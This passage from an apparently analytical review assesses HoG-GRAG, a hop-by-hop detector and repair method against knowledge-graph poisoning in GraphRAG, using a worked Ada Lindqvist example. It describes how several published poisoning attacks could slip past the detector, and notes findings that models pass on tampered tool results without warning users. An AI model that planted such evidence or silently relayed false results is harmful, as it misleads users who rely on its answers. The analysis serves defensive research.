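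The judge's labels suggest that some clean chains in MuSiQue have a hop that no document states explicitly, a problem that will affect graphs as well. The system retrieved the paragraph that MuSiQue lists as the source for 3,275 hops, and the judge found the sub-question unanswerable at 18.3% of them. Those paragraphs mentioned the right entities without stating the fact. Mo and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 200 examples and found it somewhat too strict. Still, the judge accepted implied answers, whereas HoG-GRAG's instructions require an explicit match.

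Longer questions would also bring more false alarms. If both hops of a two-hop question are equally and independently likely to cause one, the measured rates correspond to 3.2% to 4.8% per hop. A four-hop question would then raise a false alarm 12% to 18% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because evidence for later hops is harder to find. In Mo and colleagues' test, the retrieved passages were enough to answer 68.5% of first sub-questions but only 18.5% of fourth ones. Their system searched again at every hop, using the earlier answers. A GraphRAG system that retrieves only once, before it has identified Norrvik, has a harder task.

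### When the sub-questions are wrong

Everything described so far depends on good sub-questions. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested only questions that already had a decomposition, so their results don't include errors made at step 1. An operator would need a language model to split each new question as it arrived.

*Reasoning in Trees (2026)* names inaccurate decomposition as one of two critical failures in multi-hop systems; the other is an early mistake that spoils later steps. Estimates of how much decomposition matters vary widely. *PRISM (2025)*, which uses several language-model agents to gather evidence, traced 8 of 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue to decomposition. *PRoH (2025)*, which retrieves from a graph whose links can join more than two entities, attributed 33% of its errors to planning, which includes splitting the question. Both figures are shares of wrong final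 answers, but bad sub-questions matter for a detector even when the system's final answer is right.

*From Query to Logic (2025)* compared the number of sub-questions its method generated for questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset built from Wikipedia, with the number of steps needed. The two numbers matched in 46.4% of cases. The method produced one sub-question too many in 39.2% and one too few in 12.4%.

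An extra step did not harm the answers there. The method's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.686 with one extra step, 0.479 with the right number and 0.408 with one too few. In HoG-GRAG, an extra step is more of a problem because it gives a clean question another chance to produce no answer or two answers and be flagged by mistake. A missing step weakens detection because it combines two hops into one question, which can hide a conflict like the one between Norrvik and Sundby.

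The wording of sub-questions matters as much as their number. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation (2026)* describes a problem called lost-in-retrieval, in which the search for evidence fails because a sub-question doesn't identify its subject clearly enough. HoG-GRAG doesn't search at this stage, but a vague sub-question would still confuse the model that reads the subgraph. For example, "When was the town founded?" might match every town in the subgraph.

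Sub-questions that come with a dataset can also be ambiguous. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer it reaches step by step. One MuSiQue question asks what mythology Eutychides's birthplace belongs to, and the supplied second step is "What is [the city] a part of?" The model's direct answer, "Greek mythology", was right. Working step by step, it correctly identified the city as Sicyon, but then answered that Sicyon was part of Corinthia, a region of Greece. With HoG-GRAG's instruction to list everything the evidence supports, the same sub-question could easily return a region, a country and a mythology.

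Sometimes a clear sub-question has two true answers. In another of their examples, a question asks whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married. The star was Vivien Leigh, and the model named both of her husbands at the second step. MuSiQue lists only Laurence Olivier as correct. If both marriages were in the subgraph, HoG-GRAG would report poisoning.

Madhwal and colleagues found that answering a question in steps can go wrong even when the steps are carefully prepared. They checked every decomposition by hand, removed ambiguous questions, and had nine models answer from memory, with no documents. On MuSiQue, direct and step-by-step answers agreed at most 59.7% of the time, and asking GPT-5.1 one isolated sub-question at a time lowered its accuracy from 53.9% to 46.1%. Many of the disagreements must come from facts the models didn't know, so these percentages are a poor guide to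 a system that reads its answers from a subgraph. But HoG-GRAG also puts each sub-question to the model separately, and a model that sees only "What is Sicyon a part of?" can't tell that the user was asking about mythology.

### Settings that nobody has varied

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report none for the detector, although several of its settings could change both rates considerably.

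The most basic choice is which signals to count. The false positive rate combines failures and ambiguities, so it is unclear which causes more of the false alarms. An operator whose collection is full of old and new versions of the same records might want to ignore ambiguities, but would then miss a conflict like the one between Norrvik and Sundby. Ignoring failures instead would lose most of the detections.

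The detector could also check whether the system's answer to the whole question matches the one at the end of the hop trace. HoG-GRAG doesn't make this comparison because it runs before the system answers the whole question. Bottman and colleagues found that models whose two answers agreed more often were also right more often, with a correlation across twelve models of 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the dataset. On a poisoned graph, the comparison could help when the whole-question answer and the hop trace use different towns, but not when both use the false town and reach the same false date.

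Retrieval depth is probably the most important setting. Retrieving more than five relationships would make Norrvik more likely to appear beside Sundby, and would expose more conflicts in general. It would also bring in more outdated facts and loosely related entities, which can give a clean sub-question a second answer. These two effects may not balance. In ConRAG, a different system, Zhu and colleagues found that increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to three raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, but increasing it from three to ten added only 2.3. Extra depth might similarly help detection less after a certain point, but no one has tested this.

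The detector also needs to decide when two answers are the same. "Norrvik" and "Norrvik, Sweden" are one town, and counting them as two would cause a false alarm. The published loop counts the answers on the list, so it relies on the model to combine such variants. Small differences like this are common. When Tang and colleagues accepted answers that partly matched the correct wording, the share of correctly answered questions that had a failed sub-question fell from 50–60% to about 38–49%. ConRAG merges entities when their types and tidied-up names match, and HoG-GRAG could do something similar. But if the rule were too loose, an attacker who knew about it could choose a false birthplace with almost the same name as the true one, so that the software merged the two and reported a single answer.

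Finally, the detector could repeat each hop and take a vote. Suppose the model misses 4% of the answers that are present, independently at each hop. A clean two-hop question would then raise a false alarm 7.8% of the time, close to the measured rates. Requiring two independent runs to find no answer before flagging a hop would reduce this to 0.3%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real runs are not independent: a badly phrased relation is hard to read every time. For ambiguities, it might be better to combine the answers from all the runs, so that a birthplace missed in one can turn up in another. This would reveal more conflicts but also more harmless variants.

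Voting would give the operator a threshold to adjust, which the present rule lacks. That rule checks only whether a hop has exactly one answer, so each test produced one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The results therefore don't show how many attacks HoG-GRAG would catch if the operator could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean questions.

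## HoG-GRAG's repair: rebuilding the evidence hop by hop

When its detector raises an alarm, HoG-GRAG runs the sub-questions again, this time with access to the whole graph. It builds a small new subgraph from the evidence for the answers it finds, and the language model answers the original question from that subgraph instead of the suspect evidence.

This works only if the true relations are still in the graph, as HoG-GRAG's threat model assumes. (An attacker who can cut links undermines this. In *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), removing relations that bridge one fact to another consistently reduced the retrieval of supporting facts.)

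### The procedure

The repair is a depth-first search, which follows one line of answers as far as it goes and returns to an earlier choice only when that line fails. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. Start from the first sub-question, whichever hop the detector flagged, and list every answer that the retrieved subgraph supports.
2. If the subgraph supports no answer, put the same sub-question to the full graph.
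3. Commit to the first answer on the list and keep its evidence. Put any other answers on a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the newest item. Go on to the next hop.
4. If a hop has no answer even in the full graph, take an alternative from the stack. Discard the evidence committed at that alternative's hop and after it, then carry on from there.
5. If the stack is empty, go back one hop, discard its evidence and put its sub-question directly to the full graph.
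6. If the first hop has no answer and the stack is empty, give up.
7. Once every hop has an answer, build the new subgraph from the committed evidence alone.

To consult the full graph, HoG-GRAG runs a new retrieval for one sub-question and has GPT-5 mini read the results. This narrower search is probably a large part of why the repair works. The original retrieval had to find both Ada's birthplace and Norrvik's founding year in competition with the planted relations, while a search for the birthplace alone needs to find only one true relation.

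In all four of the paper's settings, the repair used full-graph lookups far more often than it used the stack or went back a hop. Other systems, such as *SUBQRAG* (2025), also search separately for each sub-question, but only to get better answers. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues didn't compare their repair with such a system, so it is unclear how much the stack and the backtracking add.

### Ada's question, step by step

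Suppose the retrieved subgraph contains the false birthplace and Norrvik's founding year but not the true birthplace. The full graph contains both birthplaces and has no founding year for Sundby. The repair then goes like this:

| Step | Sub-question | Evidence searched | Answers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what town was Ada Lindqvist born? | Subgraph | Sundby | Commit to Sundby |
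| 2 | In what year was Sundby founded? | Subgraph, then full graph | None | Stack is empty, so go back to hop 1 |
| 3 | In what town was Ada Lindqvist born? | Full graph | Sundby, Norrvik | Commit to Sundby, put Norrvik on the stack |
| 4 | In what year was Sundby founded? | Full graph | None | Discard Sundby, take Norrvik from the stack |
| 5 | In what year was Norrvik founded? | Full graph | 1621 | Commit to 1621 |

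The new subgraph has two relations, (Ada Lindqvist, born in, Norrvik) and (Norrvik, founded in, 1621). The answering model sees nothing about Sundby.

At step 3, the search chooses Sundby again because it comes first on the list, even though Sundby has already failed. The order means little because the model is instructed not to rank its answers. If Norrvik had come first, the search would have skipped step 4.

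The repair avoids the wrong answer here only if the graph has no founding year for Sundby. If it has one, the full-graph lookup at step 2 finds it and completes the chain through the wrong town, even though the detector was right to raise the alarm. The same can happen when the subgraph contains both birthplaces, because if Sundby is listed first, the repair searches the whole graph for Sundby's founding year before it tries Norrvik. The attack's instructions rule out invented entities, so the false town will usually be a real one, and a large graph is more likely than the sparse test graphs to record when it was founded.

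The printed algorithm also has two gaps. Once the search has gone back a hop, it ignores the retrieved subgraph at every later hop, because nothing switches that setting off. More seriously, the search can run forever. If the graph contained both birthplaces but neither founding year, the search would try both towns, go back to hop 1, get the same two towns and start again, because it gives up only when the first hop has no answer. A working program needs a limit on these returns, and the released code may have one.

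Ada's repair takes six model calls, including two for step 2, on top of the two the detector already made. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report an average of 3.12 to 3.97 extra calls per question, with LightRAG needing slightly more than Microsoft GraphRAG. They don't make clear whether this includes the detector's calls, but either way most questions needed fewer calls than Ada's. The count leaves out splitting the question, because the sub-questions came with the datasets. Longer questions could need many more calls. A four-hop question with two possible answers at each of its first three hops has eight lines to follow before the last hop.

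### Ties and dead ends

A false answer at an early hop may fail at the next hop, but there is no later hop to test the final answer. If an attacker plants 1834 as Norrvik's founding year, the repair can get every earlier hop right and still find both 1621 and 1834 at the last one.

HoG-GRAG breaks this tie by counting how many pieces of each candidate's supporting evidence it also committed at earlier hops, then picking the candidate with the highest count. Suppose one description of Norrvik mentions both Ada's birth and the year 1621, and the repair used it at hop 1. Then 1621 scores one and 1834 scores zero. If the graph stores each fact as a separate relation, however, both years score zero. Equal scores are probably common in two-hop questions, where the earlier evidence comes from a single hop. An attacker who knew the rule might also exploit it by planting a passage that gives Ada's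 true birthplace and the false year.

One of the two repair failures in the paper came from such a tie. The question was when the cricket ground at the Old Trafford tram stop (misspelled "Old traffic" in the dataset) opened. The repair identified the ground correctly but found two opening years with the same score, the correct 1857 and the incorrect 1860, and arbitrarily chose 1860. The new subgraph kept only the evidence for 1860, so the answering model had no sign that the date was disputed.

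The other failure was on a question about which animated series has the same name as a Canadian-American actor born on 18 April 1953. The actor is Rick Moranis, but neither the subgraph nor the full-graph lookup answered the first sub-question, so the search never got started. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues explain that the retrieved part of the graph didn't reliably represent details such as his nationality and birth date.

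The source documents might still contain those details. When its graph can't answer a sub-question, *SUBQRAG* retrieves source documents and updates the graph from them. HoG-GRAG could do the same, but in a poisoned collection it might retrieve the planted pages again. When HoG-GRAG's repair fails, it returns no subgraph, and the paper doesn't specify what the user then receives. Refusing to answer would be safer than answering from the flagged evidence.

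### How many answers it recovered

The main result is "answer match", the share of poisoned questions that the system answers correctly after repair, which ranges from 61.32% to 84.52%. The paper doesn't say whether this is a share of all 300 poisoned questions in each setting or only of those that the detector flagged. It is probably the latter, because neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 300.

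The four published figures appear to be percentages of the questions the detector flagged, since none of them matches a whole number of questions out of 300. For Microsoft GraphRAG on MuSiQue, the published figure is 72.58%, but 217 correct answers out of 300 would be 72.33% and 218 would be 72.67%. The detector flagged 248 questions in that setting, and 180 out of 248 is 72.58%. The other three figures fit in the same way. The paper does not report the counts below, which are reconstructed from its percentages.

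| System and questions | Flagged, of 300 | Recovered | Published answer match | Recovered, as a share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 248 | 180 | 72.58% | 60.0% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 239 | 202 | 84.52% | 67.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 232 | 162 | 69.83% | 54.0% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 212 | 130 | 61.32% | 43.3% |

A random percentage would match a whole number of flagged questions only about one time in 40 or 50, so four matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The last column assumes that the questions the detector missed stayed wrong, which they should have, because the repair never ran on them.

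On this reading, the whole defence corrected the answers to between 43% and 67% of the poisoned questions. In the worst setting, LightRAG on HotpotQA, 170 of the 300 answers were still wrong. The detector missed 88 of those, and the repair failed on the other 82. The 130 corrected answers are still far better than the results of paraphrasing the question or letting the model use its own knowledge, which corrected at most 29 of 300.

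The repair cut the subgraphs to between 19.38% and 36.65% of their original size and removed 66.38% to 91.64% of the poisoned entities and relations. Cutting that much at random would also remove much of the poison. For Microsoft GraphRAG on MuSiQue, the repair shrank the subgraph by 63.35% and removed 66.38% of the poison. For LightRAG on HotpotQA, it shrank the subgraph by 75.75% and removed 74.58% of the poison, slightly less than random cutting would. In the other two settings, it removed 11 and 16 percentage points more of the poison than random cutting would.

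This comparison is rough, because the repaired subgraphs also contain new evidence from the full graph. Random cutting would also usually destroy the facts needed for the answer, while the repair often keeps them. The removal rate is also a poor guide to success, since Microsoft GraphRAG on MuSiQue had the lowest removal rate of the four settings but the second-highest answer match.

### What it did to clean questions

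The repair also runs after false alarms. For clean questions, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues do state that answer match covers all 300 in each setting, so the percentages can be converted directly to counts. This table again assumes that questions without an alarm kept their correct answers.

| System and questions | False alarms | Ended wrong | Share of false alarms spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
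| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 19 | 3 | 16% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 24 | 4 | 17% |

The repair therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one in roughly a sixth to a quarter of false alarms. The published accuracy of 97.67% to 99% is high mainly because false alarms were rare on these questions. A collection with more outdated or contradictory records would cause more false alarms, and the repair would make more correct answers wrong.

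The paper calls the losses statistically insignificant on a McNemar test with a threshold of 0.01. This test compares two results for the same questions and looks only at the questions whose result changed. If the repair made no real difference, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should be equally likely. When all n changes go in one direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

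Seven lost answers give p = 0.016 and eight give p = 0.008. No setting lost more than seven, so the exact test could not have found a significant loss in any of them at that threshold. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the seven lost answers would be significant.

The test is also an odd fit for this experiment. Every clean question started with a correct answer, so the repair could lose answers but never gain any. The result shows that repair did little damage to these 300 questions, but not that it is harmless in general. Seven losses in 300 is 2.3%, and with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be nearly 5%. Searching again for each hop might also fix the answers to some clean questions that the system originally got wrong, but the experiment couldn't measure this benefit because it excluded those questions.

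Whether an operator gains overall depends on how common poisoning is. Across the four settings together, the defence recovered about 56% of poisoned questions and spoiled about 1.6% of clean ones. If those rates held elsewhere and 10 of 1,000 questions were poisoned, the defence would recover about 6 answers and spoil about 16. Gains and losses would be equal when about 2.7% of questions were poisoned. Counting answers leaves out how much harm each wrong one does, and an attacker may choose to corrupt the questions where that harm is greatest.

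### Why not just warn the model?

A system could respond to an alarm with less computation by leaving the evidence as it is and telling the answering model that part of it may be false. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues didn't test this, but work on other systems suggests it would help only a little.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that language models have a "monitoring-control gap": a model can detect a contradiction in its evidence and still act on the false claim. They gave DeepSeek-Chat poisoned documents for 50 questions from each of two datasets. When the prompt told the model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know", the share of answers endorsing the false claim fell from 34% to 24%, and the model said "I don't know" on 82% of the poisoned questions.

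An "I don't know" should count as not endorsing the claim, but 24% and 82% add up to more than 100%, so the two figures must overlap or cover different questions. The paper also doesn't report how many of the endorsing answers came after the model had detected a contradiction, a count its argument depends on.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the gap. The researchers secretly altered the results that models received from tools such as web search and code execution. When two Qwen models passed on a false result from the code tool, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 14% of such cases, though the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final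 answers containing a false result included a warning to the user about it.

The same researchers ran a test similar to passing a detector's warning to a model. They labelled altered search results as having low reliability and told six models to take the label into account. The models still used the false information 70.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% without a label. Telling the models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the rate to 67.6%, but it also reduced their accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%.

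Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, give some reason to think that a warning could do more. They showed five models documents that contradicted facts the models had learned. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, but the models that flagged it were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was to adopt the false claim without any sign of having detected the conflict. HoG-GRAG's detector might make this failure rarer, since it would detect the conflict for the model. But a model that detects a conflict without help may do so because it has learned the subject well, and a warning wouldn't supply that knowledge.

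The warning could go to the user instead. *Architecture Matters* (2026) found that the RAG designs it tested under poisoning rarely both gave the correct answer and flagged the conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested answers that state what the documents say, what the model knows and whether the two conflict. These answers reported a conflict on 12.7% of clean records with one model and 14.2% with another. The paper did not test whether readers act on such a warning.

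Repair avoids the problem by keeping the rejected evidence away from the answering model. Yu and colleagues' defence, Cordon-MAS, goes further by withholding all the original documents from that model. One model turns the documents into short claims. A second scores each claim for risk and rejects the dangerous ones, a third checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from them.

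The risk score is R = I × (1 − S), where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with it. The system rejects any claim with R above 0.65. Suppose two pages say that Ada was born in Norrvik, one says Sundby, and I is 0.8 for every claim. Each Norrvik claim agrees with one of the two other pages, so S is 0.5, R is 0.4, and the claim passes. The Sundby claim agrees with neither of the other pages, so S is 0, R is 0.8, and the system rejects it.

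On about 50 questions from each of five datasets, this cut the attack's average success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%. But on a new sample of 100 questions from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the same version let through 46.9% of attacks, compared with 2% on the first sample. Adding a check on whether each claim was plausible reduced this to 26.5%. The system also answered only 60% of clean questions, and only 40% of those from HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues attribute the HotpotQA figure to reading each document separately, which hides chains of facts that run across documents. The scoring rule may also contribute, because a true fact that appears in only one document has no support and looks risky.

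GRAGPoison would be a hard test for this rule. If its main text and three supporting texts appear in four separate documents and only one true page gives Norrvik as the birthplace, three of the four other pages support each Sundby claim. Each Sundby claim then has a risk of 0.2 and the Norrvik claim has a risk of 0.8, so the system would keep the false birthplace and reject the true one. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests, where 70.3% of planted claims passed the risk check when several false documents supported one another.

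HoG-GRAG doesn't count sources, so repeating the false birthplace gives it no advantage once the search begins. Even if many pages name Sundby, it can't pass the second hop without a founding year.

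## False evidence that passes every hop

HoG-GRAG tests an answer only by trying to use it to answer the next sub-question, so Sundby fails as Ada's birthplace if the subgraph has no founding year for it. If the subgraph does have one, the chain continues and the mistake goes unnoticed. The last answer is never tested this way because no sub-question follows it.

Suppose that Sundby has a page of its own, which correctly says that the town dates from 1834, and that the subgraph doesn't include the relation between Ada and Norrvik. The hop trace then looks like this:

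| Hop | Sub-question | Answer | Evidence in the subgraph | Is the evidence true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what town was Ada Lindqvist born? | Sundby | Ada Lindqvist, born in, Sundby | No |
| 2 | In what year was Sundby founded? | 1834 | Sundby, founded in, 1834 | Yes |

Each hop has exactly one answer, so HoG-GRAG flags nothing and the system answers "1834". The attacker wrote nothing about founding years, and the evidence for the second hop is correct.

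A false trace passes every hop if the false answer is the only one the subgraph supports at the attacked hop, and if every later hop then has exactly one answer too. An attack on the last hop has to meet only the first condition. For instance, planted text that dates Norrvik to 1834 goes unnoticed if the true year, 1621, is missing from the subgraph.

### The two published misses

By the published rates, HoG-GRAG missed 269 of the 1,200 poisoned questions in its four settings. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe two of these misses, both from HotpotQA.

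One question asks which conference Ron Baxter's former basketball team currently competes in. The detector correctly identified the team as the University of Texas men's team. At the second hop, the subgraph contained the planted answer, the Mid-American Conference, but not the dataset's answer, the Big 12. Nothing contradicted the planted answer, and there was no third hop to test it.

The other question asks which stadium hosted the bowl game (a post-season American football match) that Jeff Tisdel won as Nevada's coach. The correct answer to the first hop is the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl, and the second hop then leads to Sam Boyd Stadium. The poisoned evidence gave the Rose Bowl as the game, and the second hop returned Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium. The researchers explain that the Rose Bowl is also a bowl game, so the second sub-question still made sense and had a stadium as its answer.

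That explanation is incomplete, because the Rose Bowl is normally played at the Rose Bowl stadium in Pasadena, while Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium is in Memphis. The second answer was therefore wrong even for the incorrect game. Either the graph contained another false relation, or the model took the stadium from evidence about a different game. In the second case, a model that read the same subgraph more strictly would have found no answer, which would have raised an alarm.

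If attackers leave true relations in the graph, as HoG-GRAG assumes, both misses might have been avoidable. If HoG-GRAG searched the full graph for every sub-question from the start, not only after an alarm, it might find both the Big 12 and the Mid-American Conference and report an ambiguity. This would require more retrieval and more model calls for every question, and would also turn up more harmless double answers.

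HoG-GRAG's published tests used only GRAGPoison, which attacks shared relations. The attacks below change the graph in other ways. The papers that introduced them did not test HoG-GRAG, and nobody else appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. The claims below about its failure and ambiguity signals are therefore predictions.

### When the true relation is gone

*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that swaps names throughout the collection, replacing a person with another person or a place with another place, without adding any text. With Microsoft GraphRAG and GPT-4o mini, the correct answer was missing from 78.4% of responses on HotpotQA and 91.4% on MuSiQue. The researchers didn't restrict the test to questions the system could already answer, so some of those responses would have been wrong anyway. On a third dataset, the attack scored 78.4%,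 while two crude attacks that mostly failed to get into the graph scored about 19%, which is probably close to the system's ordinary error rate.

Suppose the swap puts Ada's name on every page about Karin Holm, who was born in Sundby. The graph now records Ada's birthplace as Sundby, and Sundby's founding year is unchanged. A perfectly consistent swap relabels the graph without changing its shape, so a chain that had one answer at every hop still does. HoG-GRAG should therefore raise few more alarms than it does on clean questions.

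Real swaps will be less tidy because the attack replaces particular forms of a name. It could replace "Ada Lindqvist" in one sentence and leave "Lindqvist" in the next. The graph would then mix facts about two women, which could produce missing or double answers.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how often two other graph systems retrieved all the entities in the correct chain. For chains of more than two entities, the attack reduced the rate from 80.3% to 4.9% in one system and from 87.1% to 2.6% in the other. They take this as proof that the attack cuts the links needed for reasoning, but the rate would fall just as far if the systems retrieved complete chains through the wrong entities. HoG-GRAG would probably detect many of the broken chains but miss the complete but wrong ones, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

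An attacker can also replace a true relation with much less editing. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), Wen, Chen and colleagues rewrote a few passages chosen for their influence on a particular question. Microsoft GraphRAG then gave the intended false answer to 93.1% of the target questions about *The Little Prince*, and to 91.3% on average across three texts. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes a text's success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points.

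If such an edit changes the only statement of Ada's birthplace from Norrvik to Sundby, the first hop is unambiguous, and HoG-GRAG can detect the edit only if Sundby lacks a founding year. If other pages still place Ada in Norrvik, retrieval may find both towns, and HoG-GRAG can raise an alarm. A large collection with several pages about Ada would therefore be harder to poison in this way than the single long documents the researchers attacked, which may state many facts only once.

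Both attacks require an attacker who can change existing documents, which HoG-GRAG's threat model rules out. They can also leave no true relation for HoG-GRAG's repair to recover.

### Facts that appear to have changed

The KEPo attack presents a false fact as a later development of a true one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *KEPo* that the attack produced the attacker's intended answer on 72.2% of questions with Microsoft GraphRAG's local search, averaged over three datasets. With the global search, which relies on community summaries, it succeeded on only 31.7%.

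HoG-GRAG has a better chance against KEPo than against GRAGPoison, because KEPo's planted story starts from the true fact. GRAGPoison's main text mentions Norrvik only to deny that Ada was born there. A KEPo text would more likely say that biographers placed her birth in Norrvik until new records pointed to Sundby. The system would then retrieve both town names even if it found no other page about Ada. Because the detector also lists contradicted answers, it would probably find an ambiguity at the first hop.

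The attack is harder to detect when the question is about the present. If a planted page said that the University of Texas left the Big 12 for the Mid-American Conference last year, it would support only one answer to where the team "currently" competes. The model might still list both conferences, or it might reasonably list only the new one, in which case the hop would pass.

Texas did leave the Big 12 for the Southeastern Conference in 2024, so accurate pages from before and after the move would raise the same alarm as KEPo. An operator who ignored ambiguities because of such false alarms would lose the signal most likely to catch this attack.

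### A sound trace and a false answer

The detector can also find the right answer at every hop while the system gives a wrong final answer. This can happen because, when the detector flags nothing, HoG-GRAG answers from the original evidence instead of the hop trace, and the answering model may interpret that evidence differently.

The InceptionRAG attack could exploit this difference. It splits a false conclusion between two documents, neither of which states it. For Ada, one page might say that her brother was born in Sundby and another that the siblings were born in the same town. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 83.3% to 90.3% on three datasets with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although only two of the ten retrieved passages were false. Stronger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at combining the two statements.

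The detector accepts only explicit statements, so if the subgraph contains Ada's true birthplace, the first hop should return Norrvik alone and the second should return 1621. The detector then raises no alarm, but the answering model still receives the statements about her brother and may answer as if she were born in Sundby. Comparing the system's answer with the last answer in the hop trace would expose this attack. If the true birthplace is missing from the subgraph, the first hop should fail and raise an alarm.

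It is uncertain whether InceptionRAG would work on a graph, because Zhang and colleagues tested it only on systems that retrieve passages. Much of its success also came from optimised phrases added to make the false documents seem authoritative, which a model that extracts entities and relations might discard. Without those phrases, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 90.3% to 66.0%.

False summaries could have a similar effect. In *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), Park, Le and Cooper attack a graph after indexing by changing structures that the system built for its own use: summaries, links between parts of the graph, and stored scores that affect ranking. The attacker needs write access to the database, which an insider might have. They tested four combinations of system and dataset, and the best version of the attack for each one made 88% to 94% of previously correct answers wrong.

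Suppose an altered community summary places Ada's birth in Sundby while her relations in the graph still give Norrvik. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues describe a detector that checks the retrieved subgraph, but they don't specify whether this includes summaries. If it does, the detector should find both birthplaces. Otherwise, the trace will be sound even though the answering model receives a false summary.

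Summaries were the weaker target in the one direct comparison that Park and colleagues describe in detail. With Microsoft GraphRAG on HotpotQA, false summaries succeeded on 48.5% of questions and false links on 91.7%. (The paper is inconsistent about how much the attacker had to change. It attributes the 91.7% to altering 0.1% of the stored structures in one place and 4.74% in another.)

### Broken and missing links

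False links gave the best results in three of the four combinations, and altered scores did best in the fourth. Both lead retrieval away from relevant facts. If unrelated entities displace Norrvik and its founding year, one of the hops will probably have no answer, and HoG-GRAG should detect that. Its repair may still fail, because the corrupted links or scores could also keep the new search from finding the true facts.

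Small edits to the source text can also break a graph apart. Wen and colleagues tested a second attack, which changes words that show when two mentions refer to the same person or thing. The graph might then have one node for "Ada Lindqvist" and another for "the novelist", with the birthplace attached to the second. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG, after edits to only 32 words in one text and 60 in another. (The paper puts this at under 0.05% of each text, but it gives *The Little Prince* 94,496 words, which looks more like the book's length in characters.)

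The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, as they would be in a test with 20 questions. The drop in accuracy is still large, but the evidence for how it happened is weaker. In one test, only 28% of the original graph's edges remained after the researchers changed 60 words and rebuilt the graph. Language models don't always extract the same relations from the same text, and the paper has no comparison with a graph rebuilt from unchanged text, so some of the missing edges might have disappeared without an attack.

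HoG-GRAG would probably report many hop failures on such a graph. These reports would be justified, but they would look the same as those caused by poor extraction. The repair would find little to use, because the full graph would be split in the same way.

Deleting links from a stored graph should also produce failures, but there is little evidence on deletion alone. *GraphRAG-LTM* combined deletions with questions altered to mislead the retriever. *DMI-RAG*, by Fei, Fei and colleagues, mixed equal shares of deleted links, added links and changed relations. It reports that standard GraphRAG systems lost over 20% of their performance when the attacker could alter 10% of the links, but gives no separate figure for deletion.

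If an attacker deletes only the relation between Ada and Norrvik, the first hop has no answer. HoG-GRAG raises an alarm, searches the full graph, finds nothing and stops without an answer. The attacker has blocked the right answer but hasn't got a false one accepted. An attacker who also adds Sundby as the birthplace can do that, because the first hop then has one answer. If Sundby has a founding year, the false trace passes every hop, and searching the graph further won't recover Norrvik because its relation to Ada has been deleted.

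The original documents might still name Norrvik, since this attacker changed only the graph. *GraphRAG-LTM* suggests checking the provenance of relations and keeping alternative paths to the same evidence. Checking relations against the documents could show that Sundby has no source and that a birthplace is missing. This check would not help against the attacks that rewrite the documents.

### Would longer questions be safer?

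Questions with more hops cause more false alarms, but they also give the checks more chances to catch a false answer. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested only two-hop questions, so the balance between these effects is unknown for longer ones, though a simple calculation shows what it depends on.

Take a question with k hops and a false answer at hop j that is the only answer there. Suppose each later hop exposes it with probability d, and each hop of a clean question raises a false alarm with probability f. Assume that the hops are independent. Then

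chance of detecting the false answer = 1 − (1 − d)^(k − j)

chance of a false alarm on a clean question = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

The table uses d = 50%, an invented value, and f = 4%, which is consistent with the earlier per-hop estimate. It leaves out accidental alarms on poisoned questions.

| Hops | Detected if the first hop is false | Detected if a random hop is false | Detected if the last hop is false | False alarms on clean questions |
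|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 88% | 53% | 0% | 15.1% |

(HoG-GRAG's measured detection rates were higher than the two-hop figures here because they include poisoned hops that themselves had no answer or several.)

When a random hop is poisoned, going from two hops to four roughly doubles both detections and false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 questions are poisoned, the detector catches 2.5 of them and raises 78 false alarms with two-hop questions, compared with 5.3 caught and 149 false alarms with four-hop questions. In both cases, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine.

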